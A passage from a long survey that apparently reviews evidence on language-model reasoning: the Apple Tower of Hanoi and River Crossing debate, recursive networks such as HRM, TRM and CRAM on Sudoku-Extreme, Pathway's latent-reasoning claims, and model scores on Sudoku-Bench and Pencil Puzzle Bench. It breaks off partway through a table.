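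Other parts of the reply do not hold up. The first version calculated that a 64,000-token budget would run out at six or seven disks, which would have explained Apple's results. The calculation assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which they did not do. The corrected limit is 12 or 13 disks, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before that.

Lawsen also wrote that models got zeros for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems" in River Crossing, but gave no example of a model doing so. Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk tower and reported "very high accuracy", but gave no score and ran too few trials for a firm result. Because such programs are common on the web, a correct one shows that a model has learned the method, but not that it can carry out the steps itself.

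### Failures that token limits do not explain

The revised Apple paper has a strong reply to the argument about token limits. Reasoning models began to fail at Tower of Hanoi with seven or eight disks, and the list of moves for eight disks takes only about 4% of the token budget. They also mostly failed at River Crossing with three or more pairs, and at Checker Jumping with four checkers of each color, which takes 24 moves.

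Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random token choices caused the failures. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so a long answer gives it many chances to pick a bad one. When they turned this randomness off, DeepSeek-R1 never solved the eight-disk tower, which it had solved in 18.2% of attempts with the randomness on.

The paper's most damaging example is Claude's failure at River Crossing with two pairs, which takes only five crossings. Claude rejected several legal moves as violations, then missed a real violation in its final answer. Apple's prompt included a sample answer to show the required format, and that sample is a correct solution for two pairs.

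Lawsen's fallback explanation was that models stop early because they predict the answer will be too long. An informal replication that Lawsen cites provides some evidence for this, since a model broke off a Tower of Hanoi solution "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain some of the fall in reasoning effort on large towers and part of the sudden drop at eight disks, but it cannot explain an illegal move in a puzzle with five crossings. Apple's evidence against these particular models is therefore strongest on the shortest puzzles, although the longest ones got most of the attention.

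### From a failed puzzle to "cannot reason"

Even if language models could never write out thousands of moves without a mistake, that would not show that they cannot reason. Few people could write out the 1,023 moves for a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi without an error, and a sensible person would write a program instead. The models could also write such a program and explain the method.

The conclusion that models cannot reason assumes that a system either reasons completely or not at all. On that assumption, one failure to carry out an algorithm proves that every success was memorization. But people also rely on habits and rules of thumb, and they still solve new problems. It is more useful to ask how far a model's methods carry over to the tasks that matter, and four puzzles cannot settle that. A convincing case for a fundamental limit would also have to explain why further research would not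 overcome it, which Apple's paper does not attempt.

AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asked why anyone should judge the language model by itself when products such as ChatGPT already give it a code interpreter. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) similarly accepted that performance collapsed, but they attributed the collapse to the experiment and described the problem as an "agentic gap".

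Shojaee and colleagues reply by comparing their test to a math exam. A teacher who makes students integrate by hand already has the answer and wants to know whether they understand the method. This is a good reason to ban tools from the test, but it gives less support to their broad conclusion, because a teacher would not normally decide that a student who made a slip on line 40 of a calculation had no understanding of calculus.

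### Fewer moves at a time

If the length of the answer was the problem, asking for a few moves at a time should help. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on towers of 3 to 10 disks, with ten trials at each size. Each prompt gave the current position and asked for a fixed number of further moves.

Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks upward. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and began to struggle at four disks. They rarely broke the rules but often moved disks back and forth without getting closer to a solution. This is good evidence that the output limit was not the only problem.

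The results for River Crossing were very different. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 crossings. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the solution repeats the same round trip almost a hundred times. But it is nearly as long as the solution to the eight-disk tower, so length alone cannot explain why Gemini failed on the tower. The hardest river puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three.

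Gemini also had little trouble with two or three pairs and a two-person boat. The models Apple tested had failed on these small puzzles, and the reply about token limits did the least to explain those failures. The failures were real, but another reasoning model available in the same year did not have them.

### Following a plan for many steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, suspected that models often know what to do but make mistakes while doing it. They designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt lists five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn then gives the model one or more of these words, and the model must add their numbers to a running total.

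Most models got the first addition right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models in the first experiment, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. When they inserted more wrong totals, the models made more new mistakes, even though the numbers each model needed were in its input. Larger models handled long records better, but errors in the record affected them just as much. Reasoning models from the Qwen3 family did not have this weakness, so the weakness may not explain why Claude failed at eight disks.

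Sinha and colleagues then measured how many additions a model could complete in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Large models that had to answer without a chain of thought completed no more than about six. Addition is easier than the Tower of Hanoi in one respect, because a model can add the numbers in any order, while each move of a disk depends on the one before. Even so, the gap between GPT-5 and the others makes it risky to infer a general limit from a few models.

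### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model without extended reasoning, and had it make one move at a time:

1. A new call to the model receives the solution strategy, the current position and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position.
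2. The system throws away any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such answers are wrong more often.
3. It keeps asking until one answer has three more votes than any other.
4. The winning position goes into the next call.

No outside program checked the moves against the rules, so the reliability came from voting. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, then the right answer reaches a lead of k votes first with probability

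1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At 99.9% accuracy per answer, a run of a million moves without voting is practically certain to fail. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes at each move raises the chance of completing the run to about 99.9%. At 99% accuracy, a three-vote lead gives only about a 34% chance, but a four-vote lead raises it to about 99%.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, and in this experiment they nearly were. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. The error rate also changed little as the number of disks increased. This counts against a simple version of Marcus's argument, because the model is very unlikely to have seen most of those million positions in training, although the prompt did give it the rule to apply.

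The experiment shows that an error rate per move does not determine how long a task a system can complete, but not that GPT-4.1 mini could solve the tower alone. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided up the task, and the harness kept track of the position between calls. The 1,729-step elevator plan that GPT-5 produced in tests by Corrêa and colleagues is more relevant to what a model can do alone, because GPT-5 had to find the plan as well as write it out, without tools or voting.

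### Retests in 2026

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on nine puzzles, including all of Apple's except Blocks World. Their models included GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They again found that accuracy was high on small puzzles and fell steeply on larger ones, often by more than 50%.

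They interpret a sudden decline as a sign that a model relies on rules of thumb, because they expect genuine reasoning to get worse gradually. Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi contradicts this. A model that applied the right method with 99.9% accuracy per move would solve 77% of puzzles with eight disks but only 2% with twelve, because the number of moves grows so fast. They also define the point of collapse as the size at which accuracy falls most steeply, and any declining curve has such a point. It would be more useful to know whether the decline now comes at larger sizes than it did in 2025, which an overall finding of "collapse" does not show.

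*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) proposes a "learnability ceiling" for Apple's four puzzles. The ceiling depends on how local each move's effects are, how many moves are available and how quickly solutions lengthen. The argument uses a model of compounding errors, so it is weaker the more often real systems correct their mistakes.

Pushkin and Abbé, of the Swiss university EPFL and Apple, examined where the errors occur. They gave several models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, banned tools and asked for one move at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step, so voting worked well. In Checker Jumping, most steps were almost free of errors, but the models got a few of them wrong more than half the time. Voting raises the error rate on those steps because the wrong answer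 usually wins.

They solved this by having the model predict the next eight moves whenever its votes disagreed, and combining predictions from neighboring positions. A bad move often leads to trouble a few steps later, so looking ahead gives the model a chance to notice it. With 17 checkers of each color, which takes 323 moves, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 80% of runs with this method and in none with voting alone. The models Apple tested in 2025 mostly failed with four of each color, though they had to write the whole solution in one answer and had a weaker strategy.

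Each model also struggled with largely different steps. If the difficulty came from a limit on what transformers can do, different transformers should have struggled with the same steps.

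## Small recursive networks on Sudoku-Extreme, and the 0% scores of language models

In June 2025, the same month as Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking", another paper treated the failures of language models as a reason to build something else. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, described HRM, a small recursive network that never writes out a step. After training on 1,000 puzzles, it solved about 55% of a very hard set of sudokus on which three well-known language models scored 0%. (The lead author is Guan Wang of the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, not the Wang of the SATNet paper.)

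Other researchers have reproduced HRM's score but have largely rejected the original explanation for it. In 2026 people were still quoting language models' 0% scores as a fact about language models in general, but by October of that year two newer models were solving more than half of a sample of the same puzzles.

### The Sudoku-Extreme puzzles

Wang and colleagues thought that earlier sudoku tests were too easy. Elementary techniques solve every puzzle in the most widely used collection. The researchers therefore combined about 1.1 million easy puzzles with 3.1 million that sudoku enthusiasts consider exceptionally hard. To measure difficulty, they counted how often the exact solver Tdoku had to undo a guess. Sudoku-Extreme averaged 22 undone guesses per puzzle, compared with 0.45 for the handmade puzzles in Sakana AI's collection.

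They set aside a tenth of the puzzles for testing and made sure that no test puzzle was a rearranged version of a training puzzle. The full training set has 3,831,994 puzzles, but the main experiment used only 1,000 of them.

According to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), each of those 1,000 puzzles comes with 1,000 altered copies, so a network can see about a million different grids. A copy might swap all the 3s and 7s, or exchange the top three rows with the bottom three. Whoever makes the copies has to know enough about sudoku to choose changes that leave the rules intact.

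### How HRM works

HRM has two modules, one fast and one slow, which Wang and colleagues compare to fast and slow rhythms in the brain. Each module is a small stack of transformer layers with its own internal state. Call the fast state L, the slow state H and the encoded puzzle x. The network then works as follows:

1. The fast module updates its state from both states and the puzzle: new L = f(L, H, x).
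2. After a fixed number of fast updates, the slow module updates its own state once: new H = g(H, L).
3. After a fixed number of these rounds, an output layer turns H into nine probabilities for each cell, one for each digit.

(The published equation for the slow module uses the fast state from one step earlier. The released code uses the latest one, as Karasawa and Ichikawa (2026), in *HRMモデルの Sudoku-Benchへの適用*, point out.)

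With two rounds and two fast updates per round, the order is fast, fast, slow, fast, fast, slow. This sequence is one segment. HRM runs up to 16 segments on a puzzle, each starting from the states the previous one ended with. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) count 24 layers of computation per segment, or 384 over 16 segments. An ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters (adjustable numbers) has 8 layers.

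Training a network that repeats itself normally takes a lot of computation and memory, because the computer traces each error back through every repetition and has to store all the intermediate states. HRM uses a shortcut called the one-step gradient, which traces the error through only the last update of each module and treats everything earlier as fixed.

Wang and colleagues justify the shortcut by assuming that the state settles. Let F be the update and θ the parameters. A settled state z* no longer changes, so z* = F(z*, θ), and calculus gives

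dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ = (I + J + J² + …) ∂F/∂θ

Here J measures how much a small change in one state changes the next, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The shortcut keeps only the first term of the series. For example, if F is 0.5z + θ, the settled state is 2θ. Raising θ by 1 raises the settled state by 2, but the shortcut gives a rise of 1. The correction here has the right direction and half the proper size, which is good enough for training as long as the state settles.

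HRM also gets feedback after every segment, for much the same reason that Palm and colleagues measured the error at every step. The training program compares the current grid with the solution, adjusts the parameters and passes the two states to the next segment as plain numbers, so errors in a later segment are never traced back into an earlier one.

Finally, HRM learns when to stop. A small extra output estimates the value of stopping and the value of continuing, and the network stops when the first is higher. In training, the target for the stopping estimate is 1 if the grid is right and 0 if it is wrong. The target for the continuing estimate is the larger of the two estimates at the next segment. Training sometimes forces the network to continue so that it also learns from longer runs.

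### Near-perfect or 55%

HRM solved about 55% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles after training on 1,000 puzzles and their altered copies. Its near-perfect score came from training on all 3.8 million puzzles. The HRM paper's abstract mentions 1,000 training samples and then "nearly perfect performance" on complex sudoku, so a reader could easily take the two for one result.

Karasawa and Ichikawa, of the Japanese company Insight Edge, confirmed the lower figure by running the released network on the whole test set, where it scored 55.08%.

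An ordinary 8-layer transformer of the same size solved none of the test puzzles after training on the 1,000 examples, and 16.9% after training on the full set. Its score improved with added depth but not with added width. Wang and colleagues connected this to the theorems that place one-pass transformers in TC⁰, and they called chain of thought "a crutch, not a satisfactory solution".

### Repetition, not hierarchy

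In August 2025, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported that removing HRM's arrangement of a slow module directing a fast one made little difference to its performance. This is evidence against the claim that HRM succeeded because of that arrangement. ARC Prize runs a competition on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples, and HRM had scored well on the first version.

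ARC Prize's researchers replaced both modules with one ordinary transformer of the same total size and kept the rest of the system, including the repeated segments. The transformer scored within about 5 percentage points of HRM, even though it was untuned and used less computation. The number of segments mattered much more. Increasing it from one to two added 13 points, and increasing it from one to eight doubled the score.

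Most of this benefit came from repetition during training. A network trained with up to 16 segments beat one trained with a single segment by more than 15 points, even when both had to answer after one segment.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar comparison on Sudoku-Extreme, while the experiments above used tasks other than sudoku. Two simpler transformers that repeat their layers solved 51.4% and 48.4% of 500 test puzzles after the same training as HRM. A plain transformer solved almost none.

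Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) also tested variants of the design in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, and later researchers cite their work as evidence that the two-module split was not the main cause of HRM's performance. Ge and colleagues suggested that transformers struggle with logical reasoning "not necessarily because of a fundamental limitation" but perhaps because researchers have explored too few ways of using them. The ablations support this view, since a transformer that runs once fails on these puzzles, while one that runs repeatedly, with feedback each time, solves about half.

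### The Tiny Recursive Model

In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI lab in Montreal, dropped the hierarchy. The Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, has a single two-layer network and keeps a current answer and a separate working state. The network updates the working state six times, then the answer once, and runs this cycle three times per segment. That makes 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 layers of computation per segment, again for up to 16 segments.

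TRM also traces errors back further than HRM does, through all seven updates in the last round. It has about 5 million parameters, compared with HRM's 27 million. After training on the same 1,000 puzzles, it solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme.

Others have got slightly lower scores with TRM. In *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models*, Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026) trained it three times and averaged 85.7%. Davis and colleagues tested a public copy, which scored 79.5%. Both results are far above HRM's score.

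### Guessing and unfinished work

Wang and colleagues looked at HRM's intermediate grids and thought its method resembled depth-first search, with backtracking from dead ends. Ren and Liu (2026) also examined the internal states in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* and disagreed.

Averaged over many puzzles, HRM's error falls smoothly from one segment to the next. On a single hard puzzle, the error usually drops quickly to a fairly low level, stays there for many segments, and then either falls suddenly to zero or never reaches it. In some of the failures, HRM's state wanders. In others, it settles on a wrong grid that small changes cannot easily improve, and may stay there permanently.

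HRM can fail even on a sudoku with one blank cell. On very easy puzzles, it kept a correct answer only about 75% of the time after reaching it. Ren and Liu attribute this to training only on hard puzzles, which gave HRM few examples of leaving a finished grid unchanged. The failure also weakens the case for the one-step gradient, which assumes that a solved state remains stable. When Ren and Liu added partly completed puzzles to the training, the failure disappeared and the score on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 54.5% to 59.9%.

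They then gave the network more chances at each puzzle by running it on rearranged versions and by using copies saved at different points in training. All the changes together raised the score to 96.9%.

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM appears to be "guessing" instead of "reasoning". They have good evidence that it benefits from repeated attempts, but guessing doesn't rule out reasoning here, since Norvig's program also guesses. The important difference is that Norvig's program backtracks from every contradiction, while HRM can settle on a grid with two 5s in the same row.

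*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether TRM's failures were final. With no further training, TRM ran for 512 segments instead of the usual 16 on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles from a list of the hardest ones known to an online forum.

| Version of TRM | Solved within 16 segments | Solved within 512 segments |
|---|---|---|
| With attention | 59.2% | 87.5% |
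| With a simpler way of mixing information between cells | 74.4% | 91.9% |

More than two-thirds of the apparent failures were therefore unfinished computations. The attention version typically solved these late puzzles around segment 62. Once it had the right grid, it almost always kept it, and its internal state nearly stopped changing, so an observer who didn't know the solution could often tell that it had finished. The puzzles it never solved were not especially hard by the usual measure. Tdoku needed a median of 20 backtracks on them, compared with 27 on the ones TRM solved early.

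Krishna and colleagues also looked at the digits a network ranked below its first choice. They used another copy of TRM, which solved 531 of the 1,000 puzzles and broke a rule in all 469 of its wrong grids. They kept the network's top few digits for each blank cell and used a backtracking program to search for a legal grid among them. Keeping two or three digits per cell hardly helped, but with four the program found 223 more solutions. So in nearly half of the failed puzzles, the right digit was among the network's top four in every blank cell.

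Part of this result is due to the backtracking program, which would solve every puzzle by itself if given all nine digits and enough time. Krishna and colleagues also chose four digits after seeing the results for these same puzzles. But the network had clearly learned a good deal about puzzles that count as complete failures under the exact-solve rate. A limit of 16 segments can hide what a recursive network can do, much as a small token budget can hide what a language model can do.

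### Adding search, and a solver with one weight

Davis and colleagues built search into their network from the start. Like Norvig's program, it keeps a list of the digits still possible in each cell. A small recursive transformer crosses digits off, and if the puzzle is still unsolved, the system picks a cell at random and tries the most likely digit. If it detects a conflict, it restarts the puzzle. With 800,000 parameters and 1,000 training puzzles, the system solved 99.999% of the test set. It gave 4 wrong answers in about 1.27 million attempts. In its other failures, it stopped without giving an answer.

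Hoover and colleagues found that even this was more than the task needed. Their system, CRAM, assigns every completed grid a number called its energy and looks for a grid whose energy is as low as possible. John Hopfield and David Tank designed functions of this kind by hand in the 1980s, while CRAM learns one from solved puzzles. For a completed grid, the energy is

E = Σ Kᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + Σ Bᵢ(xᵢ)

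where xᵢ is the digit in cell i. The table Kᵢⱼ contains a cost for every combination of digits in cells i and j, the first sum covers every pair of cells, and Bᵢ is a cost for each digit in a single cell.

Training adjusts the penalties so that solved grids have lower energy than similar grids with errors. It doesn't have to trace an error back through a series of steps, so it took 42 milliseconds on one graphics processor, excluding program startup. Training HRM took 1.2 hours on the same type of processor, and training TRM took 2.5 hours.

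To solve a puzzle, CRAM holds the givens fixed, fills the other cells at random and changes one cell at a time to lower the energy. Some randomness helps it escape wrong grids that no single change can improve. These grids are similar to the traps that Ren and Liu found in HRM. CRAM runs four searches at once and stops when one reaches an energy as low as that of the training solutions. It solved 99.996% of the test puzzles and never returned a wrong grid.

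Nobody had told CRAM which cells constrain each other. In every training run, it learned to penalize equal digits in exactly the 810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or box. Hoover and colleagues then wrote the energy by hand with a single weight w:

E = w × (number of linked pairs with the same digit)

This version needs no training at all, and with the same search it solved every test puzzle.

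CRAM suits sudoku unusually well because each of the puzzle's rules can be written as a ban on certain pairs. Hoover and colleagues expect it to struggle on ARC-AGI, where every task has its own rule, and they warn against using "trivially solvable benchmarks" to judge whether recursive methods will scale. They are right, because if a method with one weight gets a perfect score on Sudoku-Extreme, a high score there is very weak evidence that a new architecture reasons well in general.

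### Pathway's case for latent reasoning

In March 2026, Pathway, a company developing an alternative to the transformer, announced that its BDH (Dragon Hatchling) model had solved 97.4% of extreme sudokus (Pathway, 2026). The company reported a score of 0% for "leading LLMs".

Pathway's explanation is that language models reason in text. They commit to one token at a time, and the internal state behind each token is small, about a thousand numbers by Pathway's estimate. A solver needs to keep several possibilities open at once, and a language model can do this only by writing each one down. Pathway argues that a system with a larger internal "latent" space could compare the possibilities there before answering. Scheduling staff and choosing a treatment, like sudoku, involve many interacting rules, so the weakness would matter well beyond puzzles.

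Like Valmeekam and colleagues, Pathway does not count a solver program's work as the model's own reasoning. In the TechRadar opinion piece *What Sudoku reveals about the limits of LLMs*, Pathway's chief executive adds that such programs work only when somebody can state the rules exactly. The chief executive concludes that the way forward is a better architecture, not "more parameters or longer chains of verbalized reasoning".

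Part of this is well supported. HRM and TRM solve hard sudokus in their internal states, with far less computation than a language model that writes thousands of tokens. The theorems about one-pass transformers also give a reason to expect a model to struggle when it cannot write anything down.

Pathway and its chief executive blame the transformer architecture for the 0% scores, but the scores don't show that the architecture is at fault. HRM's modules and one version of TRM consist of transformer layers, and their results show the value of running those layers repeatedly. A language model can also reconsider a digit in its chain of thought.

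The announced result is also hard to compare with others. Pathway describes its test as about 250,000 puzzles, while the Sudoku-Extreme test set has 422,786. Pathway also does not give BDH's size or say how many puzzles it was trained on. HRM scored about 55% or nearly 100% depending only on the number of training puzzles. Pathway presents BDH as an architecture for language as well as puzzles, but gives no language scores for the model that solved the sudokus.

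### Where the 0% came from

Pathway took the language model scores in its comparison from the HRM paper, according to a note under the table, and did not test any language models itself. The three models, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7, came out in early 2025, so they were more than a year old when Pathway called them leading.

Others had used the same 0% scores to make similar claims. In January 2026 Ren and Liu, citing Wang and colleagues, wrote that "even the best language models" scored 0% on hard sudokus. The TechRadar piece bases a claim about "today's most advanced models" on the three old scores. Karasawa and Ichikawa were more careful, reprinting the scores in a table but noting that they had not rerun the models.

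Wang and colleagues give few details of the original test, saying only that they ran the language models through each company's programming interface. The label for Claude 3.7 includes "8K", a limit of about 8,000 tokens. When Davis and colleagues tested newer models on Sudoku-Extreme with a much higher limit, the models averaged between about 19,000 and 51,000 tokens per puzzle. A limit of 8,000 would have cut off many of those attempts, regardless of the model's ability.

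Karasawa and Ichikawa's own tests have a similar problem. They used 100 handmade puzzles that the Japanese publisher Nikoli had supplied for Sakana AI's collection. HRM solved 98 of them, although none had appeared in Sudoku-Extreme. It needed only about three segments for a typical puzzle, which fits the low number of backtracks in that collection. The language models had no tools and did far worse:

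| Model | All digits in one answer | One digit per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 0% |

The limit in these tests was 8,192 tokens. Gemini reached it on most puzzles when it had to give all the digits at once, so Karasawa and Ichikawa removed the limit for that test, and Gemini's score rose from 0% to 2%. The token limit was therefore not its only difficulty. With one digit per turn, the models usually went wrong early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed an average of 4.87 correct digits before its first mistake or stop, on puzzles with about 56 blanks. The models failed under these conditions, but the results are not evidence about a model with a longer chain of thought.

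### A specialist against a generalist

HRM had trained only on sudoku, while the language models had no task-specific training. Karasawa and Ichikawa acknowledge this but still find HRM's performance on the Nikoli puzzles remarkable. The result is fair evidence of what HRM can do, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of architecture from the effect of training.

One way to separate them is to train a language model on the same task. Davis and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model with about 800 million parameters, on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. It solved none of 256 test puzzles, even with 32 attempts at each. On easier versions with randomly placed blanks, it was right 98.6% of the time with one blank, 55.9% with 16, and 8.7% with 32.

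This is some of the best evidence for Pathway's side. Davis and colleagues' network has a thousandth as many parameters, and it solved 96.5% after training on 1,000 puzzles without altered copies. Training alone evidently does not make up for the difference in design.

But the fine-tuned model had to write all 81 digits from the top left to the bottom right, without writing out any working. Shah and colleagues had already found that this order severely hurt performance, even though their model trained on far more puzzles. The experiment therefore counts against language models that answer immediately, but it did not test one that had learned to work through a puzzle in writing.

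The comparison also depends on the puzzle. Davis and colleagues invented Snowflake Sudoku, in which the cells form a cluster of hexagons and the digits run from 1 to 6. Given a written description of the rules, three large language models solved 96% to 100% of a sample of these puzzles. HRM would need new training before it could attempt one. Davis and colleagues also designed a network for such puzzles, but after training on puzzles of up to 36 cells, it solved only half of those with 60 cells and gave wrong answers to 31%.

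### Newer models on the same puzzles

Davis and colleagues first tested large language models on Sudoku-Extreme in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each solved none of 200 puzzles. Pathway's 0% might therefore also have been true of the leading models of March 2026, though Pathway had not checked.

However, there is reason to doubt the April scores. The same three models also scored 0% on an early version of Snowflake Sudoku, but by October newer models solved nearly all of the hard Snowflake puzzles with only a few thousand tokens each. Zeros for every model on every task look more like a problem with the setup, such as a short token budget. Davis and colleagues do not report the token budget for April.

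The October test had clearer conditions. Each model attempted the first 50 puzzles in the researchers' test order at a high reasoning setting, with up to 100,000 tokens and an hour per puzzle. The researchers offered no tools in the prompt and asked only for the finished grid.

| Model, October 2026 | Exact-solve rate | Average tokens per puzzle | Average cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 28,336 | $1.42 |
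| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 50,794 | $1.02 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 18,797 | $0.19 |

With 50 puzzles, each score has a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. Memorization probably doesn't explain the scores, because every puzzle in Sudoku-Extreme that came from elsewhere had its rows, columns and digits shuffled.

The scores are probably too low, because Davis and colleagues counted interrupted attempts as unsolved. Claude Opus 5.5 hit the token limit on 14 of the 23 puzzles it failed, and provider errors ended 6 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts and 11 of GPT-6.1 Sol's. But some failures were plain mistakes. Twelve of GPT-6.1 Sol's grids broke a row, column or box rule, and the model could have found these errors by checking its answers.

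The claim that language models cannot solve these puzzles without code is therefore false. Language models do remain well behind the best specialized models. Pathway's point about efficiency has held up much better than its point about ability. GPT-6 Astra cost $1.42 per puzzle and failed on about a third of the puzzles, while the network that Davis and colleagues trained takes about 0.04 seconds per puzzle on one graphics processor.

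## Language-model scores on Sudoku-Bench and Pencil Puzzle Bench

Sudoku-Extreme became known as a test of small specialist networks. Two other collections, Sudoku-Bench (2025) and Pencil Puzzle Bench (2026), test language models on a much wider range of puzzles. The leading score on Pencil Puzzle Bench rose from 56% in March 2026 to 97.6% later that year, although early scores on both collections had been low enough to suggest a limit on what language models could solve.

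### Sudoku with new rules

*Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) has 100 puzzles: fifteen 4×4 grids, fifteen 6×6 and seventy 9×9. Twenty of the 9×9 puzzles are hard ordinary sudokus from Nikoli. Most of the rest are variants, which add extra rules. For example, the digits in an outlined group of cells might have to add up to a given total, or the digits along a line might have to increase. Some designers invent rules for a single puzzle, such as a puzzle in which a rat looks for a cupcake in a maze of teleporters.

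Variants often start with few digits or none, so there is little to eliminate and early guesses rarely lead to a contradiction. The solver first has to find the "break-in", a deduction from the way the rules interact that settles the first few digits. In a puzzle called *Ascension*, the grid is empty. The digits on each arrow must add up to the digit in the circle at its base, and two cells a chess knight's move apart cannot hold the same digit. The break-in has three steps:

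1. The digit in one circle must also appear somewhere in a neighboring box. The rules exclude every cell there except two, and both lie on the arrow of another circle.
2. Digits on an arrow are smaller than the digit in its circle, so the second circle holds a larger digit than the first. The same pattern links five circles, whose digits must therefore keep rising.
3. The first circle is the sum of two digits, and the second is the first plus another digit. That makes the second circle at least 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Three larger digits have to follow, so the last four circles are 6, 7, 8 and 9.

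An expert found this in about four and a half minutes and finished the puzzle in about 35 minutes. The puzzle is rated only two stars out of five for difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro interpreted the rules correctly but soon resorted to guessing and did not solve it.

Sakana AI called its hardest puzzles "utterly out of reach" of the models of March 2025 and also wrote that the most challenging modern sudokus "defy search algorithms". The later paper, by contrast, says that code can easily solve variants with standard rules and many other puzzles, including *Ascension*, but not puzzles whose rules are hard to translate into formal constraints. Wizwand's *Constraint Satisfaction on SudokuBench* (2026) lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 10.3% alone and 74.7% with an external solver.

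### Sudoku-Bench scores by grid size

In May 2025 no model solved as many as 15 of the 100 puzzles. These are some of the scores when the model had to give the whole solution in one response:

| Model | 4×4 | 6×6 | 9×9 | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 73.3% | 6.7% | 2.9% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% | 13.3% | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 40.0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
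| GPT-4.1 | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The score for the whole set comes mostly from the smallest grids. Of the 14 puzzles o3-mini solved, 11 were 4×4 and only two were 9×9.

Seely and colleagues also ran a multi-step version, in which the model placed one or more digits at a time and then saw the updated grid. A single wrong digit ended the attempt. The multi-step format made little difference on the larger grids, and Gemini 2.5 Pro placed an average of 1.8 correct digits on the 9×9 puzzles. The researchers concluded that the main difficulty was finding the break-in. The *Ascension* example fits that conclusion, but a test that stops at the first mistake cannot show whether a model would have noticed the mistake and recovered.

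By late 2025 GPT-5 had the highest score, solving 33% of the whole set. According to CNET's *AI is bad at sudoku, it's even worse at showing its work*, it was the first model in these tests to solve a 9×9 variant. If so, the two 9×9 puzzles that o3-mini had solved must have been ordinary sudokus.

The newest leaderboard figure for the 9×9 puzzles alone is from March 2026. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter about AI tests, reported that GPT-5 at high effort led the multi-step version, solving 18 of 70 puzzles (25.7%). In May 2025, every model with a complete result in that version had scored zero. GPT-5 was about seven months old by March, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5.4, so the leaderboard may have lacked newer models. The figure doesn't show whether any of the five-star puzzles were among the 18. Sakana AI's statement was reasonable for the models it described, but these scores are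 weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Pencil Puzzle Bench

*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models on 300 puzzles, counting different effort settings of the same model separately. The set has 15 puzzles of each of 20 kinds, including sudoku and slitherlink, and every puzzle has exactly one solution. In slitherlink, the solver draws a single closed loop along the edges of cells, and a number in a cell gives how many of its four edges the loop uses.

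Models attempted the puzzles in two ways. For a direct answer, a model received the rules, an example and the board as text, and had to return every move at once. In the multi-turn version, it could make moves, check the board and start again. A check reports which rule the board breaks and where, such as a repeated digit in a row. It doesn't reveal the solution, so it misses a wrong digit until that digit causes a conflict. Orvalho and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 more help by having a solver mark its likely errors. Models in Waugh's test had no tool for running code.

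Waugh ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at five levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Direct answers (300 puzzles) | Multi-turn with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33% | 0% of 30 puzzles |
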